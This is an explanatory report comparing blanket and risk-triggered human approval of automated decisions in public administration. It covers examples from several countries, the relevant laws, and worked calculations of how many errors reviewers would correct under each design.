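# Reviewing every automated decision or only the risky ones: human approval in public administration

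## What an approval gate is and the two ways to place it

Public bodies make very large numbers of decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, who owes tax and who may enter a country. Software helps officials prepare many of these decisions, and in some offices it makes the decision itself. An approval gate is a point in the procedure where a decision waits until a person approves, changes or rejects it. An office can use a blanket gate, which stops every decision of a given kind, or a risk-triggered gate, which stops only those that meet a stated risk test and lets the rest take effect without a person's approval. The choice affects which mistakes an official can stop and how long people wait for decisions.

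### One claim, from application to payment

Scottish Child Payment is a benefit for families on low incomes. When a parent applies, a computer checks the application against the award criteria, according to *Automated decision making*, a page on mygov.scot, the Scottish government's website for public services. If the application meets the criteria, the computer makes the award without an official looking at it; otherwise, a case worker assesses it by hand. Payment follows the award, and a parent who disagrees with the result can challenge it afterwards.

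The software decides this claim, but in other cases it only sorts, scores or recommends. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a model that sorts messages from benefit claimants by flagging those that may point to a risk of harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* puts the volume at around 2 million messages a month, and staff still review all of them, so the flag changes only the order. A second DWP model scores how likely it is that a request for an advance, money paid before a claimant's first regular payment, is fraudulent. People who claim Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those whose health limits their work, describe their condition in their own words, and a third model recommends the closest match from an official list. An agent then checks the match and decides the claim.

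People can also be involved at several stages. Officials write the rules and test the software before the first claim arrives. A case worker can examine a claim between the proposal and the payment, and only this review is an approval gate. An auditor can pull the file months later.

### What separates a gate from other checks

Timing distinguishes an approval gate from monitoring and audits. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, concentrates in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) on the moment before a system's output takes effect, because a person can still step in then. Monitoring tracks how the system behaves overall and normally doesn't hold back individual decisions. An audit happens afterwards and depends on an audit trail, the stored records that let an outsider reconstruct how a decision was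 made.

An appeal starts only when somebody objects to a decision. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), a minister told Parliament that the department automates some decisions, though not with AI, and tells the people affected how to ask for a human review. That is a real safeguard, but the decision already stands by the time anyone uses it. It also misses errors that nobody complains about, and a claimant overpaid by the software has little reason to complain.

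Some student-aid decisions by the Finnish benefits agency Kela are a borderline case. Kela issues them as automatic proposals, which become final unless the recipient requests a review. The student has time to respond, but no official has to approve the decision. An approval gate is impossible for a chatbot that must answer at once. In its AI playbook, the UK Government (2025) asks departments to put human control into other stages, such as testing and regular checks of the live tool.

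A reviewer at a gate can override the system, which means departing from what it proposed. This formal power may have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used a profiling algorithm that client advisors could formally overrule, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

A risk-triggered gate also needs a trigger, the rule or score that sends a case to a reviewer. Scottish Child Payment uses a rule (the application fails the criteria), and DWP's advances use a score. Unreviewed cases are those that take effect without a person approving them first. A trigger should reflect both the likelihood of an error and the exposure, which means how much harm a wrong decision would do, given its size, how hard it is to reverse and whom it affects. For example, a £50 underpayment that the office corrects next month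 is a nuisance to one household but may cause another to miss the rent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), which treats the approval gate as a standard component for software that acts on its own, sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends closer human involvement above a certain value or for a vulnerable population.

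### The case for reviewing everything

Supporters of the blanket gate want clear responsibility for decisions. If a named official approves each one, a claimant or a court knows whom to ask about it. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* states that people, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions. A DWP spokesperson told The Independent that a caseworker always makes the decision to award a benefit.

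The matching tool for Employment and Support Allowance shows that a blanket gate doesn't have to cancel the gains from automation. The first version compared spelling, got 35% of conditions right and turned "chronic fatigue" into "chronic renal failure". Its replacement, a language model, matched 87% correctly in a test on 360 samples, according to DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, and now averages 91.4% a month, so roughly one match in twelve is still wrong. An agent must approve or correct every match, and then reviews the whole claim before deciding on the award. Even with these checks, DWP counts 42,500 hours saved over 780,000 cases, a little more than three minutes each.

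Equal treatment is another argument for sending every claim to an official, since nobody then waits longer because of a score. A trigger selects only some people for review, and it may do so unevenly. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department's own analysis of the advances model found non-UK nationals more likely than UK nationals to be referred for a check. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objects to the scoring itself, which it says covered around one million people in a year.

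If the trigger scores a wrong decision as safe, no reviewer sees it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public services can establish that an AI system is fit for use, argues more generally that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The study tested how cases were routed but did not measure how well reviewers performed.

### The case for reviewing only the risky decisions

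The argument for requiring approval only for risky decisions starts from reviewers' limited attention. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls continuous human oversight of all the work of AI agents impractical at scale. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) instead asks organisations to require approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments. Nearly every favourable decision in a benefits office ends in a payment, so an office that applied this example literally would have something close to a blanket gate. The framework also mentions payments above a set amount, which is easier to use.

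A trigger can reduce the number of requests that staff must review, as DWP's advances show. The department used to make all claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people, attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Now a model picks out high-risk requests and an employee examines those. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* compares officials' findings in these requests with their findings in a random control group, and reports that the model is around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. The comparison covers only fraud, not people whom the department wrongly refused.

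In the same document, DWP states that a human makes all payment decisions and that approved high-risk requests take a median of one day longer than requests "approved automatically". These statements are hard to reconcile. The natural reading is that nobody reviews the automatic approvals, and that a human decides only the requests that some control has selected for review.

Delay is harmful in itself, and it can last much longer than a day. In January 2026 Medicare, the US federal health insurance for older and disabled people, began a pilot called WISeR that checks selected treatments in six states before they are given or paid for. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road for one spinal injection because he learned only on his first trip that he needed approval. Neprash and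 Barnett compared the pilot states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Use of these injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other listed services by 19.5%, as HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The figures concern medical coverage and reflect the whole approval requirement, including the software, so they do not isolate the effect of human review. Still, they suggest that a gate can change what people ask for as well as what they get.

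Supporters of the risk-triggered gate also doubt that a hurried reviewer finds much. People who see too many requests may rubber-stamp them, approving each one without an examination that could have led to a different result. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgement. The FedScoop opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* adds that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise or institutional backing to challenge the system. On this view, requiring a signature on every file gives the public someone to blame but does little to protect them.

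Part of this disagreement is factual. An office can measure how many errors reviewers miss when they have little time for each case, and how many of the wrong decisions the trigger selects for review. The arguments from responsibility and equal treatment aren't only about the number of errors, so someone could accept all the measurements and still want an official to approve each refusal.

### Most systems mix the two

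Many public bodies let software approve applications but require a person to refuse them. mygov.scot states that Scotland automates benefit decisions only where the outcome favours the claimant. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses tools that approve the eligibility part of some straightforward visa and family applications, but its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) rules out automated refusals and even automated recommendations to refuse. Under a similar rule in *AllotNet* (2026), a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid may queue a household for human review but may not reject one on its own. This design is a blanket gate for refusals and, across all applications, a risk-triggered gate with the proposed outcome as the trigger.

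The reasoning is that a wrong refusal harms a person who may have no other income, while a wrong award mostly costs the government money. This is roughly right, but errors in favourable decisions can also harm the claimant. A claimant who is overpaid may have to pay the money back. An automatic award that is too low also counts as favourable, although the claimant gets less than they should.

Sending only doubtful cases to people creates another problem, because the referral itself is a hint that something is wrong with the file. IRCC trains its officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. DWP goes further with advances by mixing random requests in with the high-risk ones and telling the employee neither the score nor that a model made the referral.

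CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes a pilot in which the agency, which runs Medicare, aims to approve requests automatically wherever possible but requires a human clinician to review every refusal. The agency also plans to take track record into account by exempting providers whose requests consistently meet the criteria. Audits and appeals continue separately. Kela automates a decision when the law and the known facts leave nothing to weigh up. This includes some cancellations, such as when a student does not answer a request for information about academic progress. Kela does not use rules derived from machine learning for these decisions. A Finnish student can therefore lose a benefit without an official looking at the case, which the Scottish rule would not allow. In some countries, the law reserves certain decisions for a person.

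### Evidence from decisions made by people

Some of the evidence on approval gates comes from decisions that people prepared and other people checked, with no software involved. In *The Lima Declaration* (1977), the international organisation of national audit offices (INTOSAI) compared audit before a transaction with audit after it. INTOSAI wrote that checking beforehand can prevent damage but creates too much work and blurs responsibility. The blurred responsibility is a problem for supporters of the blanket gate, because when a second person signs, each signatory can blame the other.

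Such evidence is relevant to automated decisions because the reviewer's task is much the same. The reviewer is given a proposed answer, has little time, and needs more effort to depart from the proposal than to accept it. In experiments on expert advice, Spatola found that advice from humans influenced people's decisions more strongly than advice from algorithms, so people don't defer only to machines. The mistakes do differ, because a tired clerk misreads one form, while a program that matches by spelling is liable to turn every "chronic fatigue" into the same wrong disease. Studies of human decisions are therefore a better guide to how reviewers behave than to where errors will occur.

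### The example office

All the worked examples use the same invented office. It makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 300 are wrong, and its reviewers have a total of 500 hours a month. Its trigger selects 2,000 of the decisions, including 180 of the wrong ones.

| Group of cases | Cases a month | Wrong decisions | Share wrong | Time per case if reviewers spend all 500 hours on this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
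| All decisions | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 3 minutes |
| Selected by the trigger | 2,000 | 180 | 9% | 15 minutes |
| Not selected | 8,000 | 120 | 1.5% | no review under the risk-triggered gate |

Errors are three times as common among the cases the trigger selects as among all cases, about the ratio that DWP reports for fraud risk in advances. The trigger still leaves 120 wrong decisions unreviewed. Under the blanket gate, reviewers see all 300 wrong decisions, for three minutes each. The number the office corrects depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong decisions put before reviewers that they notice and correct. If reviewers detected errors as well in three minutes as in fifteen, the blanket gate would correct more of them.

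## Finding out which decisions the law requires a person to make

Before an office compares the two designs, it has to find out whether it has a choice. Some laws require a person to take every decision of a certain kind, which leaves only a blanket gate. Others restrict automation but leave open where the person comes in. One benefits system can fall under data protection law, AI regulation and the programme's own statute at once, and it has to satisfy all of them. The questions are easiest to answer in this order:

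1. May a decision of this kind take effect without a person?
2. Does it involve discretion, so that an official could lawfully reach more than one result?
3. If a person must take part, what does that person need to be able to do?
4. If the law leaves room, may the office use risk to choose which cases a person approves?

### Decisions that software may take alone

In the EU, the first law to check is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Granting or refusing a benefit has legal effects. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. A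 benefits agency rarely has a contract with a claimant, and a claimant who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. A public body will therefore usually need legislation that authorises the automation, as German tax law does for tax assessments.

An office that sends only risky decisions to a person still needs a legal exception for the rest. In the example office, 8,000 decisions a month take effect without a person, and careful review of the other 2,000 doesn't change the legal status of those 8,000. The exception has to cover every type of decision among them, which seems to include favourable ones. The EU's separate directive on data protection in law enforcement refers to an "adverse" legal effect, but Article 22 doesn't use that word. Few claimants will go to court over an award they wanted, so including favourable decisions matters most when the award is too low.

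Software can take a decision, in the legal sense, even when a person signs it. The EU Court of Justice reached this conclusion in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman's loan application after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant would be unable to find out how her score was calculated, since the lender doesn't know and the agency wouldn't have to tell her.

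The case concerned a private loan, but the same article binds public bodies. Suppose a model scores each claim for fraud and an official signs the refusals. If the official examines the file and is free to disagree, the official makes the decision. If a high score nearly always leads to a refusal, whatever the file contains, the score may count as the decision, in which case the office needs legal authority for it. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A low override rate doesn't prove that reliance is strong, because reviewers will rarely disagree with a model that is usually right.

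The UK inherited Article 22, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, London's public-sector innovation office, and the law firm Shoosmiths. An organisation can now generally automate significant decisions if it informs people and lets them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information, so an office that assesses disability benefits gains much less freedom than one that issues parking permits. LOTI adds that other data protection duties and public-sector rules often require human review even where Article 22 doesn't apply.

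### Decisions that involve discretion

The law may permit automation only for decisions that involve no discretion, as it does for Kela in Finland. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) examines American guidance on unemployment insurance that sets a similar test. In a 2012 handbook, the US Department of Labor accepts that some states let software decide narrow issues, such as whether a claimant is available for work, from the claimant's own answers. The facts must lead to only one conclusion; otherwise, an adjudicator has to intervene.

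Ho and colleagues think this line would be very difficult to police. Suppose a claimant ticks a box to say that she turned down a shift. If the form has no space for a reason, the facts seem to lead to one conclusion, but an official on the telephone might learn that her child was in hospital. Whether a case looks simple depends partly on what the office asked, so the lawyers who assess a system should read the form as well as the program.

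It also helps to break the decision into steps. Checking whether a worker earned enough during the qualifying period is mostly arithmetic, but deciding whether the worker had a good reason to quit often requires judgement. An office could let software do the calculation and send the claim to an official whenever the reason for leaving is in dispute. A legal rule about discretion triggers the review, so this works even if nobody can estimate the probability of an error.

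Legislators can change which decisions a person must make. In Australia, a bill on the national disability insurance scheme caused a dispute in 2026 because it would allow computers to make evaluative decisions, which require an assessment of someone's circumstances and not just a check of fixed facts. Supporters of such a power can cite speed and consistency. Opponents can object that a disabled person's needs may not fit the program's categories, and that nobody would have considered those needs before the decision took effect. Evaluative decisions are no easier to get right when the law allows an agency to automate them.

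### What counts as real human involvement

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a document from the Dutch data protection authority, distinguishes two points at which a person can intervene under Article 22, each with different legal consequences. If someone takes a meaningful part in the decision, it isn't solely automated and the article's restriction doesn't apply. If someone steps in later at the claimant's request, the decision remains automated and the intervention is a safeguard. An office that has no legal basis for automating a decision therefore can't make up for it by letting claimants appeal to a person.

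The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the assessor must consider all relevant factors, including those that the algorithm didn't use. An assessor whose screen shows only the score and the fields used to produce it cannot meet this standard.

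British guidance is similar. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, issued draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The law firm Stevens & Bolton explains that a decision counts as automated when no person is meaningfully involved in it. An article on the legal directory Chambers, written for employers who recruit with AI, gives two conditions for meaningful involvement: the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change the outcome. LOTI also expects the review to be timely and competent.

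In Australia's aged-care dispute of 2026, a tool assessed older people's care needs, and the human assessors had no authority to override its result. The procedure therefore had no approval gate, even if an assessor visited the person, asked good questions and entered every answer correctly. A government can quickly change both the assessors' powers and the disability bill, so the current status of either needs checking before it is cited as a precedent.

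Formal authority over a decision may not be enough to make it a human decision. In 2017, Durham's police force in England introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending, and officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation. According to the EDPS, they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS recommends that an organisation treat a system as if it ran on its own wherever staff rely heavily on its suggestions. It offers this as practical advice, not as legal interpretation, though it's close to the court's reasoning in SCHUFA.

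Under these standards, the blanket gate carries a legal risk that its supporters tend to overlook. Reviewers in the example office would have three minutes per case, which may be enough to compare a date of birth with a register but not to read a medical report and the claimant's letter. If a court found that the reviewers were rubber-stamping, it could treat all 10,000 monthly decisions as automated, and the office might have no legislation authorising them because it had never thought it needed any. An office with a risk-triggered gate knows from the start that it must find a legal basis for its unreviewed cases.

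The penalties can be large, at least for companies. In 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions about drivers, including deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. The compliance firm Dastra reports that these decisions involved no real human intervention. None of the guidance sets a minimum review time or override rate, so a public body has to be able to show from its own practice that its reviewers can and do examine cases.

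### Rules that scale with risk

Some regulators explicitly tie the amount of human involvement to the possible harm. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and allows lighter approaches elsewhere. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, but bases it on a system's purpose rather than the risk in a particular case.

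The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include, under point 5(a), AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Adding a reviewer doesn't take such a system off the list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification. The draft allows exemptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but never for systems that profile people. Under the draft, modules that jointly influence a decision are assessed together. A tool that only turns scanned forms into text might qualify for an exemption, but a trigger that scores claimants and influences how officials examine their eligibility probably wouldn't. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by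 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Article 14 sets out what oversight of a high-risk system means. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to build the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
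- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation
- stop the system

The body that uses the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to approve each benefits decision. It requires confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing and border control. For other uses, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A benefits office can therefore argue that the AI Act lets it send only the risky cases to a person for approval, but it still needs an exception under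 Article 22 of the GDPR for the cases that no one reviews.

The AI Act's requirements for these systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the start for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. Systems already in use on that date normally have to comply only after a significant design change, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without one. An agency that introduces an eligibility tool in spring 2027 and doesn't change its design therefore has until August 2030, whereas one that introduces a tool in January 2028 must comply immediately. The GDPR applies to both throughout.

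### Canada's four levels

Canada has the clearest tiered rule. A federal department must complete a questionnaire before it puts an automated decision system into operation. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the resulting score places the project on one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches these consequences, here in the 2023 version:

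| Level | Expected impact of a decision | May software decide alone? | Who must approve the system's operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Yes | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | Yes | No special approval |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | No, a person must make the final decision | Head of the department |
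| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | No, a person must make the final decision | Treasury Board |

Levels III and IV also require specific points in the process where a person can intervene. The levels roughly reflect how severe the consequences could be, not how often the software is wrong. A system with severe consequences therefore needs a human decision even if it is accurate. An inaccurate system may operate without one if the consequences are mild, subject to the directive's rules on testing and monitoring.

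The level applies to the whole project, not to individual cases. At Level III, a person must approve every decision, even if nine files in ten are simple. At Level II, the department may choose any design, including one with no human approval. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes clear that the rules also cover systems that only assist an officer, so a department can't avoid the directive by having an officer sign the decisions.

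The department answers the questionnaire about its own project, which is a weakness because a slightly lower score can remove the duty to have a person decide. Publishing the results offers some protection, as does expert review, which is compulsory from Level II upwards. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The summary of the amendments in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists improvements in transparency, senior accountability and testing, but no change to the levels at which a person must decide.

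US federal agencies follow a looser rule. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, classes AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the staff who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to seek human review or appeal. Each agency decides where in the process the human oversight belongs. Requiring human approval for every decision would satisfy the memorandum, and a well-designed system that requires it only for risky decisions could as well.

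### A blanket gate set by law: merit staffing in US benefits

Two large American benefits, unemployment insurance and the food assistance programme SNAP, come under a stricter and much older rule. States run both, while the federal government sets the framework and pays much of the administrative cost. Federal law reserves certain tasks for merit staff, civil servants whom the state hires for their ability and shields from political pressure. Congress introduced the requirement for unemployment insurance in 1939, after reports of late payments and political appointments. It did not have software in mind, but a rule that limits which people may decide a claim also excludes a computer.

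In a January 2021 letter, the Department of Labor reserved three tasks for merit staff: advising claimants on their eligibility, analysing the facts to decide a claim, and making the decision. It also required merit staff to supervise those who do these tasks, and it forbade automated findings of fraud or overpayment. As Ho and colleagues point out, the letter would seem to rule out even tools that analyse a case for an adjudicator, and it conflicts with the 2012 handbook, which accepted some automated decisions.

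For SNAP, the regulation lets only merit staff interview applicants and certify them for benefits. A study commissioned by the federal Food and Nutrition Service concluded that a worker must make the final decision on every case, although the regulation doesn't contain those words. On this reading, software may collect and arrange information but may not grant, refuse or change a benefit. The agency acknowledged that workers would have as many tasks as before, though each might take less time. Its January 2024 guidance on advanced automation hardly discusses merit staffing and relies instead on a duty to report major changes, which leaves states unsure how strict the staffing requirement is.

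The same governments also set deadlines. States must deliver SNAP benefits within 30 days, and the Labor Department expects them to make 87% of first unemployment payments within two or three weeks. In 2023, twenty states met the SNAP deadline in less than 80% of cases, and Alaska met it in 39%. Alaska had 142 staff to decide applications and said it needed nearly 200 to clear the backlog. Minnesota calculated that its unemployment office would have needed about 4,000 staff during the pandemic, but it had 1,500. Across the country, the share of first unemployment payments that arrived within three weeks fell from roughly 90% to nearly 50%.

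Ho and colleagues argue that this forced states to choose between missing the deadlines and risking a breach of the staffing rules, and that many chose to experiment with automation. The conflict is real, but the figures don't show how much of the delay came from requiring human approval. States also had computer systems from the 1970s and 1980s, unstable funding and, for SNAP, a compulsory interview. More staff or better software could have shortened the queue without removing the approval requirement.

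Michigan's experience shows why lawmakers hesitate to remove the requirement for a human decision. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's automated system accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. A later analysis found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, and most cases had received no human review before they took effect. Yet reserving decisions for staff hasn't made them reliable. In 2023, states handled 45% of SNAP refusals improperly, though this figure isn't directly comparable with Michigan's because it includes procedural faults such as inadequate notice. Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure whether a person or a machine is more likely to wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. That would be a better basis for the law than a general preference for either one. Until the rules change, though, a state that lets software refuse food assistance can't defend itself by showing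 that the software makes fewer mistakes.

### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction and rule | What needs a person | What triggers the gate | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Significant decisions, unless a contract, legislation or consent permits automation | The effect of the decision | Consider all relevant factors and change the result before it takes effect |
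| EU, AI Act Article 14 (Annex III systems from 2 December 2027) | Oversight of the system; approval of each result only for remote biometric identification | The system's intended purpose | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system |
| Canada, federal directive | Every final decision at Levels III and IV | The project's impact level | Intervene during the process and make the final decision |
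| UK, after the 2025 Act | No general gate; tighter limits for sensitive data | The data used; a request from the person affected | Influence the decision and have authority to change it |
| US federal agencies, M-25-21 | Oversight of high-impact AI, with no fixed gate | AI output as a principal basis for a significant decision | Oversee and intervene; review the result on appeal |
| US unemployment insurance | Eligibility decisions and findings of fraud or overpayment; guidance conflicts on simple issues | The type of decision; facts that allow more than one conclusion | Analyse the facts and decide |
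| US food assistance (SNAP) | Certification of applicants, with narrow exceptions | The type of decision | Interview and certify; make the final decision, on the stricter reading |
| Australia, aged-care tool disputed in 2026 | No effective gate over the tool's result | None | Assessors could not override the result |
| Australia, disability insurance bill disputed in 2026 | Would open evaluative decisions to computers | Depends on the final law | Depends on the final law |

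## Calculating whether to review every case or only some

Where the law allows either design, an office can compare them by estimating how many wrong decisions each would correct with the same reviewers. The calculation is simple, but it depends on quantities the office may never have measured, especially the detection rate. In the example office, all of these quantities are assumed.

### Errors corrected with the same staff

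The number of errors that reviewers correct is a product of three things:

errors corrected = cases reviewed × share of those cases that are wrong × detection rate

The detection rate depends on how long a reviewer has for each case, and adding cases shortens that time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, states the limit as an inequality in which the number of cases times the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewer time available. The example office has enough reviewer time to spend 3 minutes on each of 10,000 cases or 15 minutes on each of 2,000.

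Assume that reviewers detect 30% of errors in 3 minutes and 75% in 15 minutes.

- The blanket gate corrects 10,000 × 3% × 30% = 90 errors.
- The risk-triggered gate corrects 2,000 × 9% × 75% = 135 errors.

The risk-triggered gate corrects 45 more, even though its reviewers never see 120 of the 300 errors.

### How good the trigger has to be

Both designs start from the same 300 errors, so that number cancels out of the comparison. The blanket gate corrects 30% of all errors. The risk-triggered gate corrects 75% of whatever share the trigger captures. It therefore comes out ahead only if

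share of errors captured × 0.75 > 0.30

which means that the trigger must capture more than 0.30 / 0.75, or 40%, of the errors. The example trigger captures 180 of 300, or 60%.

A trigger that picked 2,000 cases at random would capture about 20% of the errors, because it would pick a fifth of the cases. To break even with reviewing every case, a trigger has to capture twice that share, because the first minutes of a review find the most errors. If detection rose in proportion to review time, the break-even would fall to 20%, and any trigger better than chance would be the better choice. If extra minutes found nothing new, the break-even would be 100%, and reviewing every case would beat any trigger that missed a single error.

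Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formula for what happens between these extremes. It assumes that reviewers find the same proportion of the remaining errors in each further minute. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. With a κ of 10 minutes, reviewers would find 26% of errors in 3 minutes and 78% in 15, close to the assumed rates. Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers only, so the formula is a reasonable starting point for an office's own estimates but does not replace them.

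Reviewers cannot find some errors, however long they spend on a case. In a benefits office, undeclared income would often be such an error. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, allow for these errors in a similar formula. If the errors are equally common among the selected cases and the rest, they lower both detection rates by the same proportion, and the break-even stays at 40%.

Research on human decisions supports the point that hurried reviewers find less. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of patent examiners, whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. An office can partly make up for short reviews by narrowing what reviewers check. In one American state, experienced caseworkers needed under 5 minutes to check only the income in a food assistance case, against about 7.5 minutes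 for a broader check, according to a case study cited by Chohlas-Wood (2026) in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. If most errors concern income, a narrow blanket gate could detect more than the assumed 30% of errors. In the example office, it would correct more errors than the risk-triggered gate if it detected more than 45%.

### Correct decisions that reviewers get wrong

Reviewers also make wrongful reversals, which are overrides that turn a correct decision into a wrong one. This calculation assumes that they wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions they see, however much time they have. Under the blanket gate, they wrongly reverse 97 of 9,700 correct decisions and correct only 90 errors, so the office would be slightly better off with no gate. Under the risk-triggered gate, they wrongly reverse about 18 of 1,820 correct decisions and correct 135 errors.

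Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show mathematically that sending a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the software on those cases. They tested this on predictions of whether a river would be too warm for salmon. They calculated that review would break even at a reviewer accuracy of 93%, and in their simulated reviews the break-even point fell between 90% and 95%.

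In the example office, the software is right in 97% of all cases, and a reviewer with 3 minutes is right in 96.9%. Among the cases the trigger selects, the software is right in only 91%, so the reviewer has much more room to improve on it. This is a strong argument for using a trigger wherever errors are rare. If the software errs in 3% of cases, reviewing every case improves accuracy only if reviewers almost never change a correct decision to a wrong one, and they must do so even less often if the software's error rate falls to 1%.

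The 1% is an assumption, but research gives reason to take the problem seriously. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews experiments in which people usually departed from an algorithm's advice in the wrong cases. It also cites an evaluation of child welfare screening in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that some judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations. Reviewers evidently differ, so another agency's average is a poor guide to how a particular team will perform.

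Reviewers may wrongly reverse decisions at different rates in the two designs. A reviewer with 3 minutes per case may approve nearly everything, and so wrongly reverse few decisions but also correct few. A reviewer who knows that a case was flagged as risky may keep looking for a fault until they find one. The example risk-triggered gate would correct more errors than it created as long as reviewers wrongly reversed less than 7.4% of the correct decisions they saw. For the blanket gate, the limit is 0.9%.

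### The cost of reviewing everything properly

Supporters of the blanket gate can fairly object that 3 minutes per case is a staffing decision. Suppose the office pays for 15 minutes on every case. That takes 2,500 hours a month, and at a 75% detection rate reviewers correct 225 errors, 90 more than under the risk-triggered gate. The extra 2,000 hours work out at about 22 hours for each extra error corrected. By comparison, the first 500 hours, spent on the selected cases, cost 3.7 hours per error. The difference arises because the remaining 8,000 cases contain few errors:

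hours per error corrected = hours per case / (share of cases that are wrong × detection rate)

An agency can check such a figure against its own results, as the US Social Security Administration does for disability awards it reviews before payment.

The figure of 22 hours per extra correction excludes wrongful reversals. If reviewers still wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions, the larger gate creates 79 more errors than the risk-triggered one, which offsets most of the 90 extra corrections. The net result is 11 fewer errors for 2,000 hours of review, or about 180 hours per error avoided.

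The office could also compromise by giving the selected cases 15 minutes and all others 3 minutes. In the 3-minute reviews, staff spend 400 hours and find 36 more errors, only about 11 hours per error, but they also change 79 correct decisions to wrong ones.

| Design | Reviewer hours | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
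| Blanket gate, 3 minutes | 500 | 90 | 97 | 307 |
| Risk-triggered gate, 15 minutes | 500 | 135 | 18 | 183 |
| 15 minutes for selected cases, 3 for the rest | 900 | 171 | 97 | 226 |
| Blanket gate, 15 minutes | 2,500 | 225 | 97 | 172 |

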